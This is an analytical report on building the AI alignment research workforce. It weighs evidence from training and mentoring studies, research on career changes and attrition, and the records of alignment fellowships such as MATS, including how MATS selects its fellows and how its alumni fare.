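Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who receives a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. They used the set of classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. The chemists had not chosen their research topics by guessing which American industries would grow after 1933. After the dismissals, American patenting per class rose by 57.8 patents a year more in these classes than in the others. These classes were also 33.9 percentage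 points more likely to be ones in which an émigré patented. If the émigrés caused the whole of the extra rise, each class they entered gained 57.8 ÷ 0.339, or about 170 patents a year, which is the 71 per cent estimate.

The 71 per cent estimate is less secure because dividing by 0.339 almost triples any error in the 57.8, including any growth in those classes that émigrés did not cause. The team attributes the difference between its estimates partly to the discrimination that kept émigrés out of the best fields. This is plausible, but 31 per cent is the safer estimate to quote.

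The most useful result for recruitment is that the extra patents came mainly from people new to the émigré classes. The team tracked 210,410 Americans who had patented before 1933. Those who had worked mainly in émigré classes became no more productive afterwards than the rest, and perhaps slightly less. But each year about 58 more people per class patented in an émigré class for the first time, a rise of 35 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they hadn't moved from another branch of chemistry. They weren't necessarily young, since some may have been experienced chemists who had never patented.

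Part of this happened through direct collaboration. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in émigré classes. The increase overstates the émigrés' influence, since many of the 47 were presumably too young to have patented before 1933. The effect on American patenting was slow and peaked only in the 1950s and early 1960s.

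Moser and colleagues cite similar evidence from Germany, where Waldinger found that doctoral students did worse after their departments lost professors, while the remaining professors published about as much as before. In both countries, senior scientists seem to have mattered most to people starting their careers.

The main weakness is that the patent classes differed in their earlier growth. When the team let each class follow its own long-run trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant, though together they still differed from zero. The evidence also comes from only 13 people, because the other half of the 26 émigrés held no American patents. In the 24 classes with a single émigré patent, the rise was only 17 patents a year and could be chance, compared with 130 a year in classes with three or more.

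When Soviet mathematicians came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians in the same fields published less and that some moved to other topics. Moser and colleagues suggest that the two groups were competing for journal space and other resources that couldn't grow quickly. This is consistent with the findings on chemistry, because Borjas and Doran studied only established mathematicians, and established chemists didn't benefit either. The mathematicians' experience suggests that a field gains most from senior arrivals when it also has money and posts for the people they attract.

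### One-hour visits to schools

Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, ran a randomised trial of outreach in 98 high schools in the Paris region during the 2015–16 school year. The L'Oréal Foundation sent 56 women scientists on one-hour visits to a randomly chosen half of the classes. The scientists described their careers, showed two short videos about scientific jobs and stereotypes, and explained that employers were short of scientists. The trial covered 19,451 pupils in grade 10 and the science track of grade 12, the last year of school. Pupils in both grades make choices at the end of the year that they can't easily reverse.

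Official enrolment records showed what the pupils did next.

| Pupils | Choice | Without a visit | Effect of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 10, girls and boys | Science track in grade 11 | 47% of the track are girls | None detectable |
| Grade 12 girls | Selective STEM course | 11% enrolled | +3.1 percentage points |
| Grade 12 girls | STEM course with mostly male students | 17% enrolled | +3.4 percentage points |
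| Grade 12 boys | The same courses | – | Small, could be chance |

An effect of 3.1 percentage points means about one extra girl in a selective course for every 32 who heard a talk, which is a lot for an hour. Almost all of the increase came from girls who were already good at maths. The visits didn't improve pupils' marks or make them like science more, but they did improve their opinion of scientific jobs, and a survey found no sign of this fading over six months. The talks seem to have persuaded girls who could already do the work that the career might suit them.

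L'Oréal's scientists had a much larger effect on enrolment in selective courses than the doctoral students and postdocs did, though the two groups spoke to similar pupils. The most effective speakers made scientific careers look attractive without dwelling on how few women have them. Pupils who learned that women are rare in science became more likely to think that women dislike it or face discrimination there. An alignment speaker who keeps stressing how few people work in the field may likewise lead an audience to wonder what is wrong with it.

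This comparison of speakers is weaker than the trial, because the women signed up for classes on a first-come, first-served basis. L'Oréal also helped pay for a study in which its employees did best, although the researchers registered the trial publicly and the enrolment data came from the government. The larger gap is that the results don't show whether the girls finished their courses or became scientists. Selective courses turn applicants away, so some of the extra girls may have taken places that other students would have filled.

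Breda and colleagues mention a similar result from Southern Methodist University in Texas, where Porter and Serra found that talks by two carefully chosen former students made women more likely to major in economics. In both places, listeners could act on the talk by choosing an existing course, whereas someone who hears a good talk about alignment usually has to work out the next step alone.

### Mentoring for people already in a field

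The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women set up the CeMENT mentoring workshops for women in junior posts at universities where promotion depends heavily on research. The organisers assigned places at random. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*, Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported an interim evaluation of three cohorts, starting with 2004. They believed this was the first randomised trial of a mentoring programme in academia.

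In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) later compared the two groups' long-run careers. Women who had attended were more likely to have stayed in academia, and more likely to have tenure at an institution ranked in the world's top 30 or 50 for economics. In *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, Ginther and Na (2021) looked for a reason. Before tenure, participants had three more co-authors than the control group, 1.6 more publications, and 43 more citations to those publications.

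Bringing ambitious people from different universities together with senior economists could plausibly produce three extra co-authors. The increase doesn't prove that the co-authors led to the tenured posts, because a woman whose research is going well also attracts collaborators.

The benefit to economics as a whole may be smaller than the benefit to participants. Top departments have a limited number of tenured posts, so a participant who gets one may displace another economist. If that economist was in the control group, the comparison counts the same post twice, once as a gain for participants and once as a loss for the control group. This probably happened rarely, since the control group was a tiny part of the profession. For a field that wants to keep its people, staying in academia is a better measure than tenure at a top department, though academic posts are limited too.

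Everyone in the CeMENT trial already had a doctorate and a university post, so it is evidence about retention and advancement, but not much about how to persuade people to enter economics. Its closest equivalent in alignment would be mentoring for people in their first research job, whom the short fellowships aren't designed for.

### How far the results apply to a twelve-week fellowship

| Programme or event | People it influenced | Exposure | Who or what decided who got it | Result |
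|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH training | Doctors early in their careers | Two or three years, full-time | Interviewers | 17 points more likely to start in research |
| Émigré chemists | Mostly people who had not patented in these classes before | Senior colleagues who worked in the United States for years | Dismissals in Germany and Austria | 31% more patents, or 71% by the second estimate |
| School visits | Final-year girls good at maths | One hour | Random draw of classes | 3 points more likely to enter a selective STEM course |
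| CeMENT | Women with junior university posts | A short workshop | Random draw of applicants | More likely to stay in academia and get tenure at a top department |

An hour in a classroom produced about a fifth of the percentage-point change that two or three years at the NIH did, a much larger effect for the time spent. The outcomes are too different to compare exactly, but the contrast makes sense. The French girls already had the maths they needed and could act on the talk by applying to a different course, while the doctors had to learn how to do research, which takes much longer.

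A twelve-week fellowship is probably long enough to show someone whether they like alignment research and to introduce them to people who might hire them. Fellowships are also supposed to teach people to do research, but the NIH results offer little evidence on whether twelve weeks is enough for that. Twelve weeks is about a ninth of a two-year NIH placement, and only 12 men left the NIH programme within a year. Their later careers resembled those of men who never joined, but 12 people are far too few to show whether a short stay does any good.

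Longer stays were associated with better results. Men who stayed two years published 49 per cent more than non-participants and were 17 percentage points more likely to start in research. For men who stayed at least three years, the differences were 106 per cent and 26 percentage points. But the keenest trainees would have wanted to stay, and the NIH had the most reason to keep the best, so the third year may have helped less than it seems.

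Imitating the programme has proved difficult. The NIH also pays for students to take a medical degree and a doctorate together, and had supported more than 10,000 by 2016, at a cost of over $100 million a year. Yet Azoulay and colleagues note that leading doctors still regularly announce the death of the physician-scientist, and they ask, without having an answer, how far the original training can be diluted before its effect fades.

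Some of what made the NIH programme work has no counterpart in alignment. The draft gathered many of the country's best young doctors in one place, 229 of them at the programme's peak, and the senior scientists there had few teaching duties. Mentors at an alignment fellowship usually supervise alongside their own research. American medical schools more than doubled their faculties between 1975 and 2005, so there were posts for NIH trainees. The doctors also took little career risk, since they could go back to treating patients, and some could count their time at the NIH towards qualifying as specialists. A machine-learning engineer can go back to industry, but twelve weeks on a fellowship don't count towards any qualification.

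The draft also brought in people who hadn't planned to do research, whereas applicants to alignment fellowships are usually already interested in alignment. Someone determined to enter the field may find another way in after a rejection, which would make a fellowship's counterfactual effect smaller than the NIH's. But the NIH programme helped men with no earlier publications at least as much as it helped the rest, so fellowships that pick applicants with strong research records may be choosing the people they can help least.

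The émigré results are relevant to the supply of mentors in alignment. They suggest that a few senior scientists who stay for years and have the means to work with others can attract many newcomers. But the German chemists had no choice about leaving their posts, so their case doesn't show how to persuade a tenured professor to change field despite the drawbacks.

### What a trial in AI safety would need

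Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial or natural experiment on outreach or mentoring in AI safety. Fellowships' reports on their alumni have no comparison group.

An outreach trial would be fairly easy to run. An organiser could list the universities that teach machine learning, send speakers to a random half of them, and count applications to introductory courses from each half. The French trial used much the same design with school classes.

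Fellowships could also run a randomised trial, because they have far more applicants than places. Azoulay and colleagues call this the easiest opportunity for designers of training programmes, and point out that biomedical researchers rely on randomised trials in their research but not in decisions about their own training and funding. A fellowship could admit its strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next group, whom selectors find hard to tell apart.

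A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. Suppose that half of the applicants who lose the draw end up working in alignment. If a fellowship raised that to 67 per cent, an effect as large as the NIH's, a trial with about 130 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If the fellowship raised it only to 55 per cent, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group for the same chance. A single programme could recruit enough people for the first trial by combining a few cohorts, but the second would require several programmes to work together.

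Drawing lots doesn't remove every problem, because rejection can itself change a career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared young scientists whose NIH grant applications fell just below the funding threshold with others who fell just above it. The two groups were nearly equal in merit, but a near miss predicted more than a 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH grant system. Some of the doctors whom the NIH turned down in the 1960s and 1970s may have been discouraged in the same way. If so, part of the programme's apparent benefit was harm to those it rejected. A fellowship that draws lots could tell rejected applicants that chance had decided, which is easier to hear than a judgement on their ability.

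## Career data on changing field and leaving research

Databases of papers, grants and patents cover far more people than any trial. They can show what usually happens to researchers who change subject, and how soon most researchers stop publishing. Nobody assigns scientists to change subject at random, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial, but they allow rough estimates of career risk.

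### The pivot penalty

The further researchers move from their earlier work, the fewer people tend to cite the result. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) named this the pivot penalty in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study of millions of papers and patents. They measured the distance of a move by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the author's earlier papers cited. If u and v are the two lists of citation counts, one number per journal, then:

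distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The distance is 0 if both lists contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no journal in common.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher has always drawn half of their references from NeurIPS and half from ICLR, and their new paper draws half from NeurIPS and half from a psychology journal. NeurIPS is the only shared source, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each list has a length of √0.5, so the bottom is √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The distance is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

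Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their paper was to be among the most cited in its field and year, and the decline was steep. Larger moves were also less likely to lead to a published paper. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades. It held for junior and senior researchers, in small and large teams, and with or without grants.

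The penalty for moving to a distant field persisted during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite the urgent need for research. Scientists from all fields switched to studying the virus, often moving unusually far from their earlier work. Papers on COVID-19 attracted many citations as a group, but those whose authors had moved furthest still did worse than the rest. Urgency seems to raise the reward for everyone who joins a field without making up for what distant newcomers lack. Something similar may be happening in alignment, where conferences accept more safety papers each year.

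One objection is that people may change subject because they have run out of good ideas, in which case their next paper would have done badly anyway. The pandemic is partial evidence against this, since scientists whose earlier work was going well moved into COVID research. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the working paper, praised the paper's data and broad scope but said it explored the benefits of changing subject too little. The reviewer also suggested that the rewards of a large move may come later. This matters for new fields, because a field with only eight members, like phage research at the time of its first meeting, can't produce many citations however good the work is.

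### Changing subject before a doctorate

Hill and colleagues' evidence suggests that established scientists face the penalty because their expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the old subject. New graduates have little of any of these to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they avoid the penalty, using 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023.

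Changing subject is common at this stage, with 38.5 per cent of applicants choosing a programme outside the subject of their last degree. The team used the vocabulary of about ten million abstracts to measure the distance between subjects on a scale from 0 to 1. Applicants who changed subject moved an average of 0.305, about as far as from physics to astronomy (0.32). The distance from computer hardware to computing theory was 0.07, and from psychology to neuroscience it was 0.64.

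After allowing for grades, test scores, university rank and other differences, the average move lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, would have had the same effect. Applicants may be able to avoid most of this penalty by having a referee in the new subject. The average move lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 points for applicants without such a referee and 0.3 points for those with one. This difference was statistically significant on two of the team's three measures of distance, but not on its main one.

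Once enrolled, the average mover was 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time than a similar student who had stayed in their subject, which can mean finishing later or not at all. Movers had about as many papers and citations as students who stayed, and were no more likely to produce an outstanding record. The publication result is rather uncertain, because the team matched students to papers by name and counted the 28 per cent it couldn't find as having published nothing. Xiang and colleagues also warn that they can't show that moving caused the slower graduation; restless students, for example, might both change subject and leave.

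The data come from one university, and an admissions penalty isn't directly comparable with a citation penalty. Even so, the admissions penalty looks small next to the citation penalty that established researchers face, and the choice of referee may reduce it further. A student who wants to do a doctorate on alignment could spend a summer working with a supervisor in the field and ask for a reference, which costs much less than a second degree.

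### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Funders can offer money to offset these drawbacks. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much it takes, using the NIH's requests for applications, which invite proposals on a set topic and reserve money for them. Scientists can also apply to the NIH's open competitions on any topic, so answering a targeted request usually means shifting their research towards its topic.

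Myers used an algorithm that compares the terms in two documents to score how closely each request matched each scientist's earlier papers. Shared terms count in proportion to their rarity, so a term a hundred times rarer than another counts a hundred times as much if the two documents use both terms equally often. Pairing roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the requests gave 20 million pairs, and the scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800.

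Myers then estimated how much more likely scientists were to apply when a request was closer to their past work, and how much more likely when it offered more money. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the extra money needed to get a scientist to move a given distance from past work. Myers also accounted for the number of rivals each scientist could expect, since more money attracts more applicants.

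Similarity mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, a small step on the similarity scale, took four times the funding.

The American Council on Science and Health describes a step of this size as going from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same research animal and approach. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Likely next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in the same species and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, and even these span two standard deviations.

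The average grant in Myers's data paid about $400,000 in its first year, including overheads, so quadrupling it to $1.6 million would add $1.2 million. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of about $333,000. The figures probably differ because Myers's main analysis leaves out overheads.

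The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A one-in-five chance of $400,000 has an expected value of $80,000. A funder could quadruple that by offering $1.6 million at the same odds or by raising the chance of winning the original grant to four in five. The second option may suit a small field better, since it reduces uncertainty without requiring anyone to run a larger laboratory.

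In practice the NIH paid a much smaller premium. Grants won through targeted requests were only about 9 per cent larger in their first year than comparable open grants, so the requests must mainly have attracted people already close to the topic. The American Council on Science and Health reports that many went back to their main interests when the grant ended. The targeted grants may still have been good value, because Myers estimates that the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

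The fourfold price probably overstates what it would take to move a machine-learning researcher. Biomedical scientists often own a piece of equipment worth more than $100,000 that may be useless for a new topic, whereas someone who trains models can use the same computers and code for alignment. But researchers' return to their old topics suggests that a one-year grant to try alignment may not be enough to make people stay.

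### How soon researchers stop publishing

The career risk of entering a new field should be compared with the rate at which people leave established ones. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, followed authors in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. The time it took for half of a cohort to leave fell from 35 years for those who entered in the 1960s to five years for those who entered in the 2010s.

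Over the same period, the share of researchers who never led a paper in their whole career rose from 25 to 60 per cent. Some are students who helped with one experiment. Others are specialists in software, instruments or data whom large teams need permanently, so a career in a supporting role can be good if someone funds it.

Other studies give different rates, mainly because they count different people. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 wealthy countries who first published in 2000, and excluded anyone with only one paper. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015) included such people among its 1.3 million computer science authors. About 53 per cent of the 1.3 million never published after their first year, but about 95 per cent of the rest continued from each year to the next. The last column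 of the table gives the constant yearly rate of leaving that would produce each study's result.

| People followed | How many stopped | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, ecology and robotics, 1960s entrants | Half within 35 years | 2% |
| Astronomy, ecology and robotics, 2010s entrants | Half within 5 years | 13% |
| Scientists in 38 countries, first paper in 2000 | A third within 5 years, half within 10 | 7–8% |
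| Computer science authors, first year | 53% | – |
| Computer science authors, later years | About 5% a year | 5% |

More recent work hasn't contradicted this. *Survivors in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2026) found that about a third of scientists were still publishing after 19 years. It also cites an earlier finding that fewer than 1 per cent of scientists publish at least one paper every year for 16 years or more, so gaps in a publication record are normal. *Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* (2025) found 75 per cent of its earliest group of doctoral graduates, and close to 50 per cent of later groups, in Portuguese research institutions five years after their degree. Some of the others may have been doing research abroad.

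Careers aren't shortening everywhere. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* (2016) found that the share of American doctoral graduates who publish fell in astrophysics, economics and psychology, stayed roughly level in chemistry and rose in genetics. National conditions also seem to matter a great deal. Among women in medicine who began publishing in 2000, 42 per cent in Germany were still publishing ten years later, compared with 72 per cent in Portugal.

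A last publication is an imperfect sign that someone has left research. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that their method counts a scientist who moves to a company and stops publishing as having left science. It would also count many alignment researchers as having left, such as someone who moves from a university to a non-profit and reports their results in blog posts and technical reports, even if they are doing more research than before.

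Much of the one-time authorship in AI safety is therefore normal. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 87 per cent is higher than the 53 per cent in computer science, but their sample covers fewer venues and years, and many of its authors had only just started. *TeamTree analysis* (2021) also found that the large majority of authors in research on biological clocks published in a single year. Most of those who stayed had ties to both a mentor and collaborators in the field. This fits the importance of mentorship in the phage group, though people who stay also have longer to form such ties.

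Milojević and colleagues found that early productivity was related to whether researchers stayed. But early productivity, early citations and the number of early collaborators all failed to reliably predict which individuals would stay. Choosing fellows by their publication record may bring in better researchers, but it is unlikely to improve retention much.

Departure rates also affect how fast the number of mentors can grow. The earlier calculation used a rate of 5 per cent a year, which matches the rate for computer scientists past their first year. If mentors left at the 13 per cent implied for recent entrants to astronomy, ecology and robotics, their numbers would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of 16. The calculation also used a figure of two people trained per mentor each year, which may be too high. Wu and colleagues divided the credit for each newcomer among the experienced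 co-authors of their first papers, and found that about 87 per cent of active senior researchers earned credit for no more than one newcomer in a year.

### Short and long moves into alignment

Nobody seems to have applied these distance measures to alignment, so this estimate is rough. A machine-learning researcher who takes up interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training moves only a short distance. They cite papers from mostly the same conferences, use the same tools and submit to the same reviewers, so the pivot penalty should be small. This may be why so many safety papers come from people outside the field's organisations.

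Moving from machine learning to the mathematical theory of agents or to AI governance is a big change of field. The researcher has to learn a new literature and meet new people, fewer of whom will be impressed by their earlier papers. The distance to AI control is harder to judge, because its experiments resemble ordinary machine learning but few of its results appear at machine learning conferences.

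A software engineer who joins an alignment team to build its experiments may keep doing familiar work, and would count as a supporting author at most. To lead research, the same engineer would have to learn to choose questions, design experiments and write papers, even if the subject is close to their earlier work. Learning this took the NIH's young doctors two or three years. Citation data can't measure an engineer's move into leading research, because the engineer has no earlier papers to compare with later ones.

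Most of an engineer's financial risk comes after the fellowship. Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 a year takes twelve weeks off for MATS. They give up about $46,000 in salary and receive a $15,000 stipend, a loss of $31,000. If they then take an alignment job that pays $50,000 a year less, they lose another $250,000 over five years. A larger stipend would help people who couldn't otherwise afford the twelve weeks, but would barely change the total. An alignment job at a company that pays market salaries would remove most of the loss.

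Publishing helps alignment researchers keep other careers open. An interpretability paper at NeurIPS counts towards an ordinary machine-learning career, so a researcher who writes one a year can leave alignment with a record that other employers understand. Someone who writes only internal reports may have learned just as much but will find it harder to prove. Leading at least one paper also matters, because many researchers never do.

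The option to return is most useful to researchers who haven't moved far from their old field, because going back means changing field again. An interpretability researcher who still trains models every week could probably return to a machine-learning job after three years with little trouble. Someone who spent those years on governance or abstract theory would have to make a second large shift, and machine learning would have changed in the meantime.

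## Records of the alignment training programmes

Publication databases don't cover people who haven't published yet, including many of those training for alignment work. Training programmes have more information about them, from applications, mentors' ratings and lists of alumni. But the organisers choose which records to publish and use the same figures to attract applicants and donors, so the published figures probably make the programmes look better than they are.

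### From a first course to a fellowship

Introductory courses reach by far the most people. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It reports training 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and now puts its total at more than 10,000. The courses are free and online. Some cover biosecurity or AI governance, so only some of the 10,000 studied alignment. BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants for people to change career or start projects.

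BlueDot also claims that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found neither a definition of an impactful role nor a headcount behind the percentage. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's count of everyone working in AI safety in 2025. Either most of these roles are outside AI safety or the 25 per cent describes only some of the graduates.

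Bootcamps are much smaller. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time. ML4Good runs bootcamps for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want to prepare for a fellowship or a job. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator teaches part-time over 14 weeks, for people who can't leave a job or family for months. Its organisers' report, *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, gives BlueDot's target as 100,000 people in four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year. The bootcamps have room for only a tiny fraction of them.

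Part-time projects let people try research while keeping their job or studies. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs participants with mentors remotely and pays no stipend. It took about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts participants into teams under a research lead. Many of the leads are still learning to run a project, so the camp can grow without waiting for experienced mentors, though its participants presumably learn less from experts. According to Thomas-Walters, the camp's annual budget is $60,000 to $300,000.

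The full-time fellowships pay much more. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's programme page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time afterwards, so the fellowship also works as a long job trial. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

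Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes like these in 2026. Even the lower figure is well above 1,200, the upper estimate of the field's whole technical staff in late 2025. Some of the people finishing programmes will work on policy, and some will finish two programmes in the year.

### What MATS offers

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) publishes more about itself than most of the other programmes. For the twelve weeks that begin in January 2027, it will pay fellows $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 total, up from $15,000 in summer 2026. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, and fellows on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

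According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, or about twelve hours over the programme, plus messages between meetings. Some mentors give two or three hours a week. Research managers on MATS's staff also meet most fellows weekly to help them plan their work and get past obstacles. In the largest group of projects, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences.

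Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants got one. In its autumn 2026 announcement, MATS advertised $7,680 a month for the extension phase and another $8,000 a month for computing. With an extension, fellows train for nine to fifteen months in total, well short of the two or three years that the NIH gave its young doctors.

By the end of 2025, MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years, and by mid-2026 it counted 527 alumni. It ran two cohorts of about 100 in 2025, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and added a third yearly cohort that autumn. In late 2025, while appealing for donations, Ryan Kidd, one of its two directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The cost must be higher now, because the stipend and the $24,000 that MATS's website lists for computing already come to $43,200.

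Researchers willing to mentor have not been scarce. For winter 2024–25, MATS had 80 places, and 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. However, some willing researchers may not be able to mentor well. In a 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that the least useful mentors were generally those with very little time or little experience of supervising.

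### How MATS chooses its fellows

Until recently each mentor or group of mentors, which MATS calls a stream, reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. The fullest account of that round is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It is on a website that is separate from MATS's own and names no author or publisher. The analyses use application forms, mentors' ratings and survey replies that outsiders wouldn't normally have, and they recommend changes for the next round, so the author was probably an employee or contractor of MATS.

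The tables seem to be genuine. One lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, which with about 100 places gives an acceptance rate of 6.9 per cent. Kidd has separately put the rate for that round at about 7 per cent of people who completed every stage.

The figures below come from the tables, because the written summaries are less reliable. According to one summary, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table beside it, in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, shows that share falling from 44 per cent in summer 2024 to 35 per cent in winter 2026. In the same table, the share with doctorates drops from 28 to 8 per cent in one round, but that round's column adds up to only 75 per cent, so many answers are probably missing. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent wrote much of the text.

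In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model marked the applications against written criteria. About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. Their score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

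Half of the mark for technical execution came from machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. The system also reduced the research mark by 15 per cent for experience in a neighbouring area and by 40 per cent for experience in a distant one. This builds a kind of pivot penalty into admissions, because a physicist would get less credit than an interpretability researcher with an equally good research record.

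In the third stage, applicants chose particular streams, and mentors set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026, excluding seven duplicates among the 2,210 completed applications.

| Stage reached | Applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an application | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
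| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| At least one stream took an interest (test, interview or ranking) | 519 | 65% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went on a waiting list.

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of those who entered the first stage and about 7 per cent of those who completed an application. A year later, the rate for completed applications had fallen to 5.7 per cent.

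The announcement for autumn 2026 estimated that applying would take one to two hours, but that covers only the first stage. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records the 22 hours one applicant spent on an unsuccessful MATS application for winter 2026: four on the general application, thirteen on applications to individual streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The applicant did reuse the MATS answers for other fellowships. If each of the 519 people who interested a stream in summer 2026 had spent 22 hours, they would have used about 11,400 hours in total, or roughly six working years.

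According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. The paper's table shows that among applicants who reached the third stage on the empirical track, mentors ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers, although its summary claims that mentors don't see the two groups very differently at that stage. Some people may have improved between attempts, or perhaps only the stronger ones tried again.

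### How well applications predicted mentors' ratings

Mentors rate their fellows on four qualities: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. For three cohorts, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits a formula that predicts the average of these ratings from facts in the application, such as coding score, education and reviewers' marks. R-squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the formula accounts for, from 0 if the application doesn't help predict them to 1 if it predicts every rating exactly.

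| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.26 |

The summary puts the share below 25 per cent in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three. The average of the three is 23 per cent, which may be what the author meant. The sample sizes are also uncertain, since another page on the site, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, gives 37, 58 and 55 fellows for the same analysis.

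These values could be too high or too low. A formula with several inputs, fitted to only about sixty people, will partly fit chance patterns, so it would do worse on a new cohort. But only people who got in have ratings, and applications would probably predict more if MATS also admitted weak applicants and had mentors rate them. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, because the few short people who become professionals are exceptional in other ways.

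The same problem affects the site's main recommendation, to give the coding test less weight. Scores on the test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. Anyone who got in with a poor coding score must have impressed the selectors in some other way, which would hide any link between coding and research.

Another result supports the test. In summer 2026 MATS sent 14 people to the mentors because of their coding scores, although their overall scores were too low to qualify. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 people who had only just qualified in the normal way.

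The ratings are crude. A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one quality tends to rate them highly on all four, and a single general impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. The quality of fellows may not have changed, or mentors may have judged each cohort by its own standard.

The overall score also did not predict results on a take-home test that Anthropic designed. The correlation was 0.05 among the 87 people who took it, although they too were a selected group.

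The scores seem good at identifying people who have little chance but poor at ranking the rest, so a strong applicant rejected by MATS has learned little about their ability.

### Where alumni go

| Programme | Outcome | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts |
| Talos, a governance fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Appeal for donations |
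| MATS | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security | Its website |
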